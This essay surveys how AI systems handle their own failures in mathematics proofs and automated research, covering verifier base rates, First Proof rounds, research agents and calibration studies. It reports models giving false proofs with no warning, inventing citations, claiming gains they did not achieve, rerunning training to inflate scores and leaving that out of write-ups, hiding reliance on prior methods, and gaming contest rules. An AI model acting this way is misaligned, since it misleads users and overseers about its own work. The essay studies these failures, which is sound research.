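Of the 13 solutions, *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, counts five as seemingly new and eight as already in the literature. Feng and colleagues count four new ones. They exclude Problem 397, which turned out to be almost the same as a question in a 2012 Chinese Olympiad selection test, and that probably explains the difference.

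The agent was right about all six First Proof problems, but it had solved, in the intended sense, only one in fifteen of the Erdős problems it claimed to have solved. It abstained on 488 of the 700 Erdős problems, so the verifier was rejecting a great deal. Why was so much of what it approved wrong?

### How base rates change what approval means

Suppose that a share π of a system's attempts are right. Its verifier accepts a share *a* of the right attempts and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

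πa / (πa + (1 − π)b)

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs and 20% of incorrect ones. If 60% of 1,000 proofs are correct, it accepts 540 correct proofs and 80 incorrect ones, so 87% of the proofs it accepts are correct. If only 2% are correct, it accepts 18 correct proofs and 196 incorrect ones, so 8% of the proofs it accepts are correct.

| Attempts that are right | Attempts accepted | Accepted answers that are right |
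|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 87% |
| 10% | 27% | 33% |
| 2% | 21% | 8% |

The verifier is equally good in all three rows, but the share of wrong proofs differs, and on hard problems almost all the proofs it checks are wrong. For even half of the accepted proofs in the last row to be correct, the verifier could accept no more than about 1.8% of the wrong ones.

The first row resembles Aletheia's First Proof result. If each of six answers had an 87% chance of being right, all six would be right 43% of the time, so an imperfect verifier can still produce a perfect score. The second row resembles the Erdős result if we count every technically correct answer, including the 50 that missed the intended problem. Aletheia claimed to have solved 30% of the problems, and 31.5% of the graded answers were technically correct. This match does not measure Aletheia's verifier, because many other combinations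 of π, *a* and *b* would fit as well.

Base rates may not be the whole explanation either. The Erdős runs used an older underlying model than the best version available in January 2026. The 50 misdirected answers are also a different kind of error. A verifier that misreads the question the same way the generator did can check every step correctly and still approve an answer to the wrong question.

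Repeated attempts let more wrong proofs through. Suppose a verifier accepts only 7% of wrong drafts, but the agent may submit three drafts for each problem. If the verdicts are independent, the verifier will accept at least one wrong draft on 1 − 0.93³ ≈ 20% of the problems that the agent cannot solve. More attempts also give the agent more chances to find a correct proof, but on a problem far beyond its ability, they only add chances for a wrong proof to be accepted. The mathematician therefore needs to know how many drafts the agent discarded before the one she is reading.

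### How four systems presented their failures

In the second round, the First Proof organisers ran the systems themselves, giving them up to 24 hours and no human help. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for ten new problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Two or three specialists graded each answer without knowing which system had written it. An answer passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

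Three of the four systems were harnesses, which are programs that call a model many times to plan, write and check. ProofCouncil and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, and Momus, from Princeton, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The fourth system was GPT-5.5 Pro on its own. The last column shows how many failed answers included a statement that they were incomplete, based on the editors' summaries.

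| System | Answers | Passed | Failed | Failures that admitted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| UCLA Moonshot | 10 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 10 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Momus | 10 | 1 | 9 | 3 |

Of the 34 answers that made no such admission, 17 passed, so a mathematician given one of these at random would have had an even chance of getting a sound proof.

Momus appears the most candid, though perhaps partly by accident. Its developers reported that technical faults corrupted at least four calls and that the coordinating program inserted some disclaimers into the output. One of its three admissions, on Problem 9, also opens an answer that then continues largely as if the proof were complete.

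GPT-5.5 Pro never reported that it had not found a proof, but its prompt discouraged such reports. OpenAI supplied an instruction to work very hard and "not return until a complete proof is achieved". A model that follows this instruction can only return a proof or keep working, and the prompt does not describe how to report failure.

On Problem 4, about maps between four-dimensional boxes, a $10 run of GPT-5.5 Pro on its own returned a false proof with no warning. A $951 run of ProofCouncil, a harness using much the same model, made some real progress. It reduced the problem to an inequality that it could not justify, and stated clearly that it had not proved the main result. On Problem 5, GPT-5.5 Pro claimed a complete and unconditional proof, while the UCLA harness listed sufficient conditions and acknowledged that it had established none of them. Six of the harnesses' eight failures carried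 no warning, but these two cases suggest that an inability to notice gaps does not fully explain why GPT-5.5 Pro gave no warning.

Some apparent abstentions result from technical errors rather than a model's judgement. ProofCouncil returned nothing on Problem 6 because of server errors, although GPT-5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both solved it. An error in *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of proof search with several models, is harder to spot. A Gemini 3.1 Pro prover wrongly claimed to have solved a problem with the value 3/5 and wrongly dismissed a known bound of 2/3. The program recorded rejections from three verifiers, but only the Gemini and GPT verifiers had found faults in the proof. The Claude verifier had returned an error message, which the program stored as a rejection. This did no harm here, but the program would also have rejected a correct proof after the same error.

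### How a failed proof hides its gap

The referees in the second round repeatedly noticed that the answers treated routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hard one. In GPT-5.5 Pro's five failures, the hard step rested on a citation, an appeal to "standard arguments", or both.

On Problem 4, the model quoted a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, the mathematician who had set the problem, but the paper contains no such theorem. The supposed theorem was essentially the statement to be proved, so the rest of the proof was trivial. On Problem 8, the model covered the easy material at length but gave the crucial step only one vague paragraph, which cited important works that had no bearing on it. On Problem 10, the model cited a paper for the main technical result but gave no hint of how to apply it.

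Problem 3 asked when a weighted sum of random yes-or-no variables reaches its average with at least a certain probability. GPT-5.5 Pro based its proof on two lemmas that it credited to published work, but the cited sources contain neither. The referees noticed that a slightly weaker version of one lemma would imply a form of Csóka's conjecture, which is open. Readers can use the same test without finding the error, since a lemma stated in passing that would settle a famous open question is probably unproved.

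Other gaps are much harder to see. The proof for Problem 5 cited a real result as if it held everywhere, but the result holds only "almost everywhere", meaning it can fail on a set of measure zero, and the argument needed it to hold without exception. The answer had even identified this as the key point. The organisers remark that a non-specialist would have trouble locating the error.

Better search tools have changed the kind of false citations models give, but have not eliminated them. Feng and colleagues describe a model without internet access that invented a paper on pretzel knots, including its authors, journal and page numbers. After training in the use of search, their model mostly cited real papers but still misquoted them. In one answer, it credited a "classical result" on prime factors to a 1976 paper by Galambos that exists but does not contain the result. Checking that a cited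 paper exists does not catch this kind of error, so a reader also has to open the paper and look for the theorem.

A bad citation does not prove that the argument is wrong. Its seriousness depends on how much of the argument relies on the cited result and whether anyone has proved that result. GPT-5.5 Pro's answer to Problem 2 passed even though it credited a result about Möbius bands to the wrong author, because the result was true and a correct reference repaired the proof. The citation error in ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8 was more serious. The answer presented a claim as known, but one of the two references given for it covers only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought that the claim was probably true, but they spent a long time looking for a proof and concluded that it would take substantial work.

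A proof can also be sound but answer an easier question. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem than the one in Problem 4, and Momus attacked Problem 10 with an invented definition of its central concept. Other examples are the 50 misdirected Erdős answers and GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's refutations of two flawed conjectures, L2 and L30, on technicalities. Reading the proof line by line will not reveal the mismatch. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which tests AI checkers on answers from the second round, therefore has a model compare what the proof establishes with the problem as posed before the checking begins.

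### What happened when wrong answers cost points

In October 2026, the organisers ran a third round with ten problems and a new scoring rule. First Proof (2026) introduced negative scores so that a blank would score higher than a wrong answer. Scores run from −1 to 1, a blank earns 0, and an answer that scores at least 0.5 counts as correct (*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, 2026).

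| System | Main models | Answered | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra Pro and others | 10 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | 10 | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 10 | 0 |

Only Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left problems blank. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −1, then under the threshold rule a system should answer whenever its chance of being right exceeds 50%. ProofCouncil and GPT-6 Astra were right often enough to gain by answering every problem. Humanize, which runs on an open-weight model (one that anybody can download), submitted ten answers with major errors at a cost of about $2,000, and would have done better to submit nothing.

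Siege left five of the ten problems blank, and 60% of the five answers it submitted were correct. GPT-6 Astra got a higher percentage right across all ten, so Siege's selection did not produce a more reliable set of answers than a system that made no selection. It could still have been a good selection for Siege if its chances on the other five problems were below one half. GPT-6 Astra must have solved at least two of those five and ProofCouncil at least four, so the technology of the time could solve most of them, though Siege may not have been able to.

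Accuracy had also improved since June. GPT-6 Astra answered all ten problems for $36 and got seven right, while GPT-5.5 Pro got five right on the earlier set for $117. An answer from GPT-6 Astra deserves more trust on problems of this kind because the system is right more often, even if it is no better at noticing its own errors.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems

On October 6, 2026, a week before those results, OpenAI published the largest collection of machine-written proofs. It contains 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, written by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026) reports that in most cases a single agent produced the result from a single prompt.

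*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) classifies 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or roughly 6% of the problems posed. They include some of the most important results in recent mathematics, so the low success rate doesn't indicate a weak model. But it gave the model more than 3,600 opportunities to present a failure as a proof.

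The published results don't show how often the model admitted defeat. If it claimed to have solved 400 problems and admitted defeat on the rest, nearly all of its claims survived filtering, and a mathematician could trust it when it reported success. If it claimed to have solved 2,000, more than four fifths of its claims were filtered out, and whoever or whatever filtered them did most of the judging. The published results would look the same in both cases. Neither the number of false claims that OpenAI filtered out nor its full procedure for choosing what to release seems to be public. Leech and colleagues note that only ten of the proofs come with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

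Adamczewski and Bloom, drawing on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, describe announced solutions with no list of attempts as "a numerator without a denominator". OpenAI did better by giving the number of problems, which is the denominator for a success rate. But to judge the model's honesty about its failures, we would need the number of times it claimed success.

Some errors survived the selection. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of one sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two had borrowed. By October 10, Leech and colleagues had counted the same three withdrawals and 14 repairs, and they point out that repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics.

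Together these affect about 2% of the manuscripts. That figure is low, but it covers only four days, and specialists can take months to check a long proof. The 42% of results that come with a complete Lean proof need much less checking, so any remaining errors of reasoning are likely to be in the others.

The three withdrawals also show how an undetected gap in one proof can carry over into others when a model builds on its own work. The release includes a 62-page solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for the rational numbers, which asks whether an algorithm can decide, for any polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release. If each of the three papers independently had a 95% chance of being sound, the chance that all three were sound would be 86%.

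## Do research agents recognise that a project has failed?

A specialist or a proof checker can eventually settle whether a proof is correct, but empirical research usually has no such definitive check. When experiments on a new training method give weak results, somebody has to judge whether the idea is bad or the test was too small. An agent running the project alone has to make that judgement itself.

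A research agent whose project has failed may not notice, may notice and carry on as before, or may notice and leave the failure out of its report. All three end in a weak paper, so a reader who sees only the paper can't tell them apart. The remedies differ, though, because an agent that hasn't noticed the failure can't report it however honest it is, while one that has noticed doesn't need better judgement. Logs from two 2026 experiments record what the agents did and wrote as they worked, so some of these cases can be separated.

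### Two questions from unpublished papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main research questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up the findings. They call this a shadow evaluation. A member of each original team, who had spent months on the question, then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

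One question, from a team that included researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was whether a language model's personality can be described as a position in a "trait space" and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The other question concerned TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions about tables of data from a set of examples. These models' accuracy can fall unnoticed when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that works without the right answers for the new data, goes off only when accuracy has fallen, and uses some property specific to these models.

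Both agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from different companies. Each had six days, $3,000 in credits for running the model, additional credits for GPU experiments, and web access. Each could check its remaining time and money at any moment, and could call on a reviewer, a separate agent that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form.

The human reviewers rejected both papers.

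| Criterion | Personality paper | TabPFN paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, "Reject" | 1, "Strong Reject" |
| Reviewer's confidence (out of 5) | 4 | 5 |

Before the runs, twelve collaborators estimated the chance of at least a weak acceptance, with a median of 30%. Most also expected the agents to get stuck in technical errors, which didn't happen. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented GPU machines that kept crashing.

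### An early retreat

The human reviewers found both agents' starting hypotheses reasonable and close to their own first ideas. Within ten hours, both agents had given up their most ambitious aims. The agent working on the personality question had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods. It settled on the first method after five hours, when a quick test gave encouraging results, and ignored the other two.

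The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them in the first fourteen hours, mostly on small tests with artificial changes to the data. It had more than 100 hours left but never revised its approach again. Instead it changed the goal, arguing that no detector of the required kind could exist and writing this up as a negative result. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who reviewed the paper, agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work, but he objected to the "huge leap" from a few failed signals to the claim that none could work. The agent had mistaken its own failure to find a detector for evidence that none could exist.

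The paper proposed a simpler alarm that uses only the model's predictions. Its AUROC for distinguishing harmful from harmless changes in the data was 0.76 on artificial changes but 0.60 on real ones. Nguyen thought the alarm largely repeated published methods.

The personality agent used just over a third of its credits and the TabPFN agent about 40%, although the instructions encouraged them to use the rest. Under the threshold rule, stopping would have been sensible only if continuing meant giving up something of value. But the agents had no other use for the credits and could still submit their existing drafts if a fresh attempt failed, so even a 5% chance of a much better paper would have justified starting again.

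Kirgis and colleagues suspect that the agents have little sense of how much they can do in an hour, because they learn from text written by people but can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. That would fit the AgentTime results, in which newer agents usually overestimated how long their tasks would take.

### Fifteen reviews without an acceptance

The agents' own reviewer read successive drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. The TabPFN agent alone went through ten rounds of review and revision, and each ended in a "Weak Reject". The human experts later made many of the same criticisms.

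| Paper | Human expert | Agent's own reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | A few failed signals can't show that no signal works | Six hand-designed statistics with no effect don't establish that there is no advantage |
| TabPFN | The paper offers no original positive contribution | The results are weak and largely confirm what people already believed |
| Personality | The five traits look hand-picked | The traits are hand-picked and make the easiest possible case |
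| Personality | Counting words typical of a trait may be a circular way to measure it | A fixed word list may measure the topic rather than the trait |

Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents answered such criticisms by narrowing their claims and adding caveats until the paper could pass as honest. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personality paper, observed in a progress report that the agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". He also found the final text so hedged that he could hardly tell what the agent had done, and the agent's own reviewer had complained of a 40-line block of hedges.

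The agents responded to the reviews. After its first draft scored 3 out of 10, the personality agent ran the stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. In a later test, it gave a rival method the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. Near the end, it spent nine hours on a new method, which failed, and recorded the failure. The agent was willing to withdraw individual claims when the evidence contradicted them. But neither agent abandoned its project and started over, although each could have given the question to a new subagent that didn't know about the earlier attempts.

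The agents may have kept revising their papers partly because the verdicts were mild. "Weak Reject" suggests that a paper needs more revision, whereas the human experts' verdicts were "Reject" and "Strong Reject". Kirgis and colleagues think that better-calibrated reviews might have led the agents to change direction. If so, the agents failed to act partly because they knew that their papers fell short but not by how much. The reviews also mixed the fatal flaws with many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious.

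The agents also gave too much weight to a favourable outside opinion. They had access to three external AI reviewing tools, and one, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts. The other two and the agents' own reviewer were much more critical, but both agents cited the favourable verdict in their final reports.

The agents' own reviewer rejected two papers that deserved rejection, but a reviewer that rejects everything would have the same record. Its fifteen verdicts were on successive drafts of the two papers, so they are far from fifteen independent tests, and an AUROC cannot be calculated without any successes. Kirgis and colleagues concede that they cannot establish the reviewer's accuracy. A simple check would be to give it the original teams' papers and see whether they score higher. The criticisms that matched an expert's are better evidence than the verdicts,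 because an indiscriminate reviewer would not be especially likely to pick out the flaws that an expert finds most damaging. But a long enough list of complaints will include some of those flaws by luck.

### Could the agents have reported failure?

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their design required the agents to submit a paper and "offered no option to abstain", and that this may have pushed the TabPFN agent towards a negative-results paper. OpenAI's prompt for GPT-5.5 Pro in the second round of First Proof had much the same flaw.

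However, the agents did report failure in another way. As the original 120-hour deadline approached, they submitted their drafts with completion reports that gave the verdict of their own reviews, "Weak Reject", and listed what they would do with more time. The experimenters then added 24 hours. The TabPFN agent used most of the extension, and its final draft received another "Weak Reject". Somebody who had delegated the project and read the completion report would have learned that the paper was not good enough for the conference, but not that the approach should be abandoned.

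The papers were also fairly candid. Nguyen called the TabPFN paper's honesty "commendable" and thought it sometimes overstated its limitations. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign in the code and logs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a stronger conclusion. This surprised many of the collaborators, most of whom had expected to find selective reporting. Subagents invented or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

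These two agents failed and, within the limits of the task, said so. We still don't know whether, or how early, they would have reported that the project had failed instead of finishing a paper, because their only other option was to keep working on it. An agent that stopped on the second day and explained why would have saved its user four days.

### A second model and the limits of two projects

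Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol at its "ultra" setting in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. As before, the reviewer rejected the drafts, the experiments were too small to support strong conclusions, and the agent reported a negative finding rather than inventing a positive one. But this agent found and used a real dataset in which the data had shifted, which the Opus agents had barely tried to do.

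GPT-5.6 Sol made the opposite mistake and spent its full $3,000 budget in just over two days, leaving nearly 100 hours unused. It spent most of the money testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. This doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is more persistent than Opus 4.8, because the harness restarted it with a new review whenever it stopped with money and time left, so it never had to decide for itself whether to give up.

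The rerun makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but doesn't rule it out. OpenClaw had a bug that crashed the sessions of Anthropic's reasoning models. The experimenters' fix restarted the session with a short summary and pointed the agent back to its files. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the personality run. An agent that keeps losing part of its memory may look like one that doesn't learn from its failures. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the two runs had very different numbers of restarts but failed in the same ways. With only two runs, that argument is reasonable but not strong.

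The sample is also only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had their own answers to the research questions and may have preferred a paper that resembled theirs. Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", in a side comment that he said he wouldn't put in a review. But the most serious criticisms don't depend on this preference. The agents' own reviewer, which had never seen the original papers, also objected to the hand-picked traits and the overly general negative result.

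It is harder to judge the claim that a human researcher in the same position might have changed course much earlier, because no person worked on either question for six days under the same conditions. The human teams took months, and Kirgis and colleagues don't report how long those teams spent on dead ends.

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, report that their team spent over a hundred hours analysing the logs. Both are known for doubting that AI will soon automate AI research, and they say this could have influenced the study. They recruited some collaborators who don't share their views and published the resulting disagreements.

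### Reruns that exploit noise

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a task with a numerical target that the research group Epoch AI gave to agents. An agent has to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model and beat a strong existing baseline. The experimenters compare its improvement with that of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the SDPO paper, each received 3,000 GPU-hours and had no internet access.

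Judged generously, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the changes that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance, although the model claimed that it had. (Kirgis and colleagues mention that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research. That may have lowered its score, but it wouldn't explain what the model left out of its write-up.)

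When the agents made little progress, both repeated almost identical training runs. The score of a training run depends partly on chance, so repeating it and keeping the best result makes a useless method look better. Suppose that a method has no effect and that scores are normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of one point. The best of five runs will then average about 51.2, and the best of ten about 51.5. A reader who doesn't know that 51.5 is the best of ten runs will mistake it for an improvement of 1.5 points.

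According to Owen and Bye, the transcripts show that both models recognised that the reruns would falsely inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (versions of the model saved during training). In its write-up, it mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some of the measures. GPT-5.6 Sol didn't mention them at all in its write-up.

The write-ups also described the new mechanisms in detail but left out how little those mechanisms contributed. They barely acknowledged earlier work, even where the models' reasoning showed that the models had based their methods on it. Owen and Bye say that the statements in the write-ups weren't directly untrue, so a reader could not have found the problem by checking each sentence and would have needed the list of runs.

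Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so the test could no longer measure whether they could invent such a method, but it could still show how they described their work. Astra achieved the highest score with a partial reimplementation of SDPO and had searched the starting code for the name "SDPO", but its write-up did not mention SDPO or any other existing method as the basis for its own. The main novelty Fable 5.1 claimed was a change that had contributed little to its score.

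Fable 5.1 also gave up on implementing SDPO after several negative experiments, and this is a rare case in which we know the abandoned approach could have worked. The implementation may have been faulty or needed more runs, but Fable 5.1 was wrong to treat the approach as a dead end. An agent that gives up more readily will waste less time on hopeless projects but will also abandon more good ones. Simply telling agents to change course after bad results could therefore make them worse at research.

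More recent tests suggest that the newest models still fail at open-ended work often enough for it to matter whether they recognise failure. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models, including those two, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on tasks from its own work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and that its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Both findings are human judgements of the work, so they do not show whether the models knew it was poor.

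### What the logs can establish

If an agent writes that its reruns are fishing for better scores, the logs show that it noticed the problem. But an agent may also notice a problem without mentioning it, because a model doesn't necessarily write down everything that affects its behaviour. The logs are therefore much better evidence of failures to act and to report than of failures to notice.

The evidence from the Opus 4.8 runs points most strongly to a failure to act. The agents received the rejections and repeated them in their completion reports. They had the tools to start again and more than half of their credits left. The TabPFN paper's claim of impossibility is another example, although it looks at first like a failure to notice. The agent's own reviewer had identified the faulty step, but the claim was still in the paper that Nguyen read.

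The collaborators who read the logs disagree about why the agents didn't act. Some think the agents lacked creativity, while others think they had settled on an early conclusion and couldn't revise it. Starting a fresh copy of the agent might help in the second case, but not if the model had no better ideas to begin with. The instruction to deliver a paper may also have been a cause, and changing it would be the easiest remedy to try.

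InnovationEval is evidence that models fail to report problems they recognise, though the problem in this case was narrower than the failure of a whole project. The transcripts show that the models knew their reruns would inflate the scores, but not that either model considered its method worthless. A model could believe in its method and still exaggerate the evidence for it. Owen and Bye leave open whether the behaviour was intentional cheating, genuine confusion or simply incoherent, but the effect is the same for someone who has only the write-up.

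The evidence for failure to notice is the weakest. The overly mild reviews in the shadow evaluations point to it, and so does *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, a LessWrong post about a contest to train an image classifier as fast as possible. Fable cut the record from 1.98 to 1.83 seconds, but it also exploited loopholes in the rules "both knowingly and unknowingly". People had to regrade much of its work to separate the real gains from the rest. An agent that doesn't know it has broken a rule can't report it, so asking agents to be more honest would solve only part of the problem.

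GPT-5.6 Sol took part in both experiments. In the shadow evaluation it registered its hypotheses and reported a negative finding, but in InnovationEval it left out its reruns. The difference may come from what counted as success, since a conference paper can present a negative result, whereas a method that doesn't beat the baseline has failed. InnovationEval would then resemble a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". But the harness, the instructions and the question also differed, so this explanation remains a guess until somebody gives the same agent the same project under both definitions of success.

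## How well calibrated are models when they judge research ideas and results?

Claude Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO after a few bad experiments, although the method works. With better research judgement, it might have persisted. Researchers rely on such judgement constantly, because running an experiment takes far more work than thinking of one. They also have to assess answers they could not have produced themselves. Judging how an experiment will turn out or whether an answer is right differs from forecasting one's own success, but these judgements are easier to score because somebody eventually runs many of the experiments.

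### Spotting the real result

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) introduces BrainBench, a test built from 200 abstracts in the *Journal of Neuroscience*. Each item pairs the real abstract with a version that has a different result. A model's choice is the version with the lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts the text. On average, the models chose the real abstract 81.4% of the time, and 171 neuroscientists did so 63.4% of the time. Counting only answers from the people with the most expertise on each item raised the human average to 66.2%.

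Luo and colleagues call the models calibrated because the models were right more often when the difference in perplexity was larger. That is evidence of discrimination but not of calibration, because a difference in perplexity isn't a probability and so can't be compared with a success rate.

It is also debatable how much this reflects an ability to predict experiments. The models did much worse when they saw only the altered sentences, so they were using the background and methods. But in *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024), models trained on text written backwards also excelled at the test, which suggests that statistical patterns account for much of the performance. The test also provides both results, so test-takers never have to come up with one themselves.

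The models may have been trained on some of the abstracts. Luo and colleagues checked for memorisation by looking for text that was hard to compress but easy for the models to predict, and found none. But for models whose training data is public, this measure barely differed between articles in that data and articles outside it. The models did no better on items from early 2023 than on later ones, which is more reassuring.

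### Choosing the better idea

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models the harder task of reading descriptions of two methods from the same AI paper, with the results removed, and predicting which won on more benchmarks. In each of the 1,585 test pairs, at least one method was newer than GPT-4.1's training data. GPT-4.1 got about half of the pairs right. After training on 6,000 older pairs, and with a tool for finding earlier papers, it got 77% right.

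Each model judged the same two ideas twice, in opposite orders, and inconsistent answers counted as wrong. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, so a score of 50% shows some skill, although the paper describes the untrained models as no better than random guessing.

For comparison with humans, panels of five specialists judged 45 pairs on language processing. The majority vote was right on 22 and the trained system on 29. The 95% interval for the system's accuracy runs from about 50% to 77%, so the size of its lead is very uncertain. Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. The experts spent nine minutes on each judgement and evidently had little basis for choosing.

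The system was also right on 21 of 33 pairs comparing an unpublished idea with an existing method. Coin tosses would do at least as well about 8% of the time, and always choosing the existing method might do better than the system if most new ideas fail. Wen and colleagues report the system's choices but no probabilities, so their results don't measure calibration.

Training on past results again made a large difference in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, by Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026). A small 8-billion-parameter model reached 77.1% accuracy on pairs from public leaderboards, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training.

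More recent models have some of this skill without special training. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose changes to working solutions of eight machine-learning tasks. Five models then predicted the new score for each of 269 changes. The table gives score changes in units of the standard deviation of outcomes on the same task. R² is the share of variance that predictions and outcomes have in common. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

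| Model | Right direction | R² | Predicted change per unit of actual change | Actual change per unit of predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

A model's calibration depends on how large a change follows, on average, when it predicts a change of 1. For Opus 5.5 the answer is about 0.8, which is R² (0.49) divided by the slope of predicted on actual changes (0.61). By this measure all five models that Bansal and colleagues tested exaggerate, so a user who wanted realistic numbers should shrink the models' predictions. Bansal and colleagues conclude instead that every model underestimates large changes, since an actual gain of 2 went with a predicted gain of only about 1.2 for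 Opus 5.5. But any sensible forecaster would show this pattern, because nobody can foresee every spectacular success and predictions should therefore vary less than outcomes.

The direction scores may overstate the models' ability too. In half of the cases the experimenters asked for changes that would improve the score, and in the other half for changes that would worsen it. The proposals were plausible, and many moved the score in the unintended direction, but a model that could recognise the intention would have had an advantage. In ordinary research every idea is meant to help, so the good ones are harder to pick out.

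A model's forecasts can still save computing. In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol predicted which run in a set of partly completed training runs would finish best. For pretraining, continuing only the run it picked came close to the best final result and used at least a third less computing than continuing the runs that were ahead at that point. For fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, its forecasts gave no improvement.

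Choices in the middle of a project seem harder. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested 14 models at points where an agent's work could go in different directions. The models averaged 51% on research decisions and 36% on engineering decisions that required them to spot a mistake before the original agent did.

### Stated probabilities

*SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), shows the widest gap in calibration between models and people. It has 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Fifteen models answered between 14% and 26% correctly, and human specialists about 20%. The models and specialists also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The specialists were right on about 5% of the questions they gave the lowest rating and 80% of those they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of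 the time whatever rating they gave.

Since the specialists' overall accuracy was about 20%, they could have given the top rating to at most about a fifth of the questions. A scientist could trust their predictions on those questions and run the experiment for the rest, but the models' ratings would not help her decide which predictions to trust. The models did better on questions that the specialists rated as feasible, so some questions were easier for the models, but their own ratings didn't reflect this. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

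Later models can at least rank hypotheses. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 biological hypotheses, such as that a drug makes a gene less active in a certain cancer cell, along with results from related experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol had an AUROC of 0.737 and Opus 5 had 0.752. But both models gave probabilities that were too low, so neither had a significantly better Brier score than the 0.25 from always answering 50%.

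The experimenters balanced the set so that exactly half of the hypotheses were supported. If most such hypotheses fail in ordinary research, the models' low probabilities would be reasonable there and wrong only in this test. This difference can't fully explain the poor calibration, because telling the models to start from 50% improved their calibration only modestly and made their ranking of the hypotheses worse.

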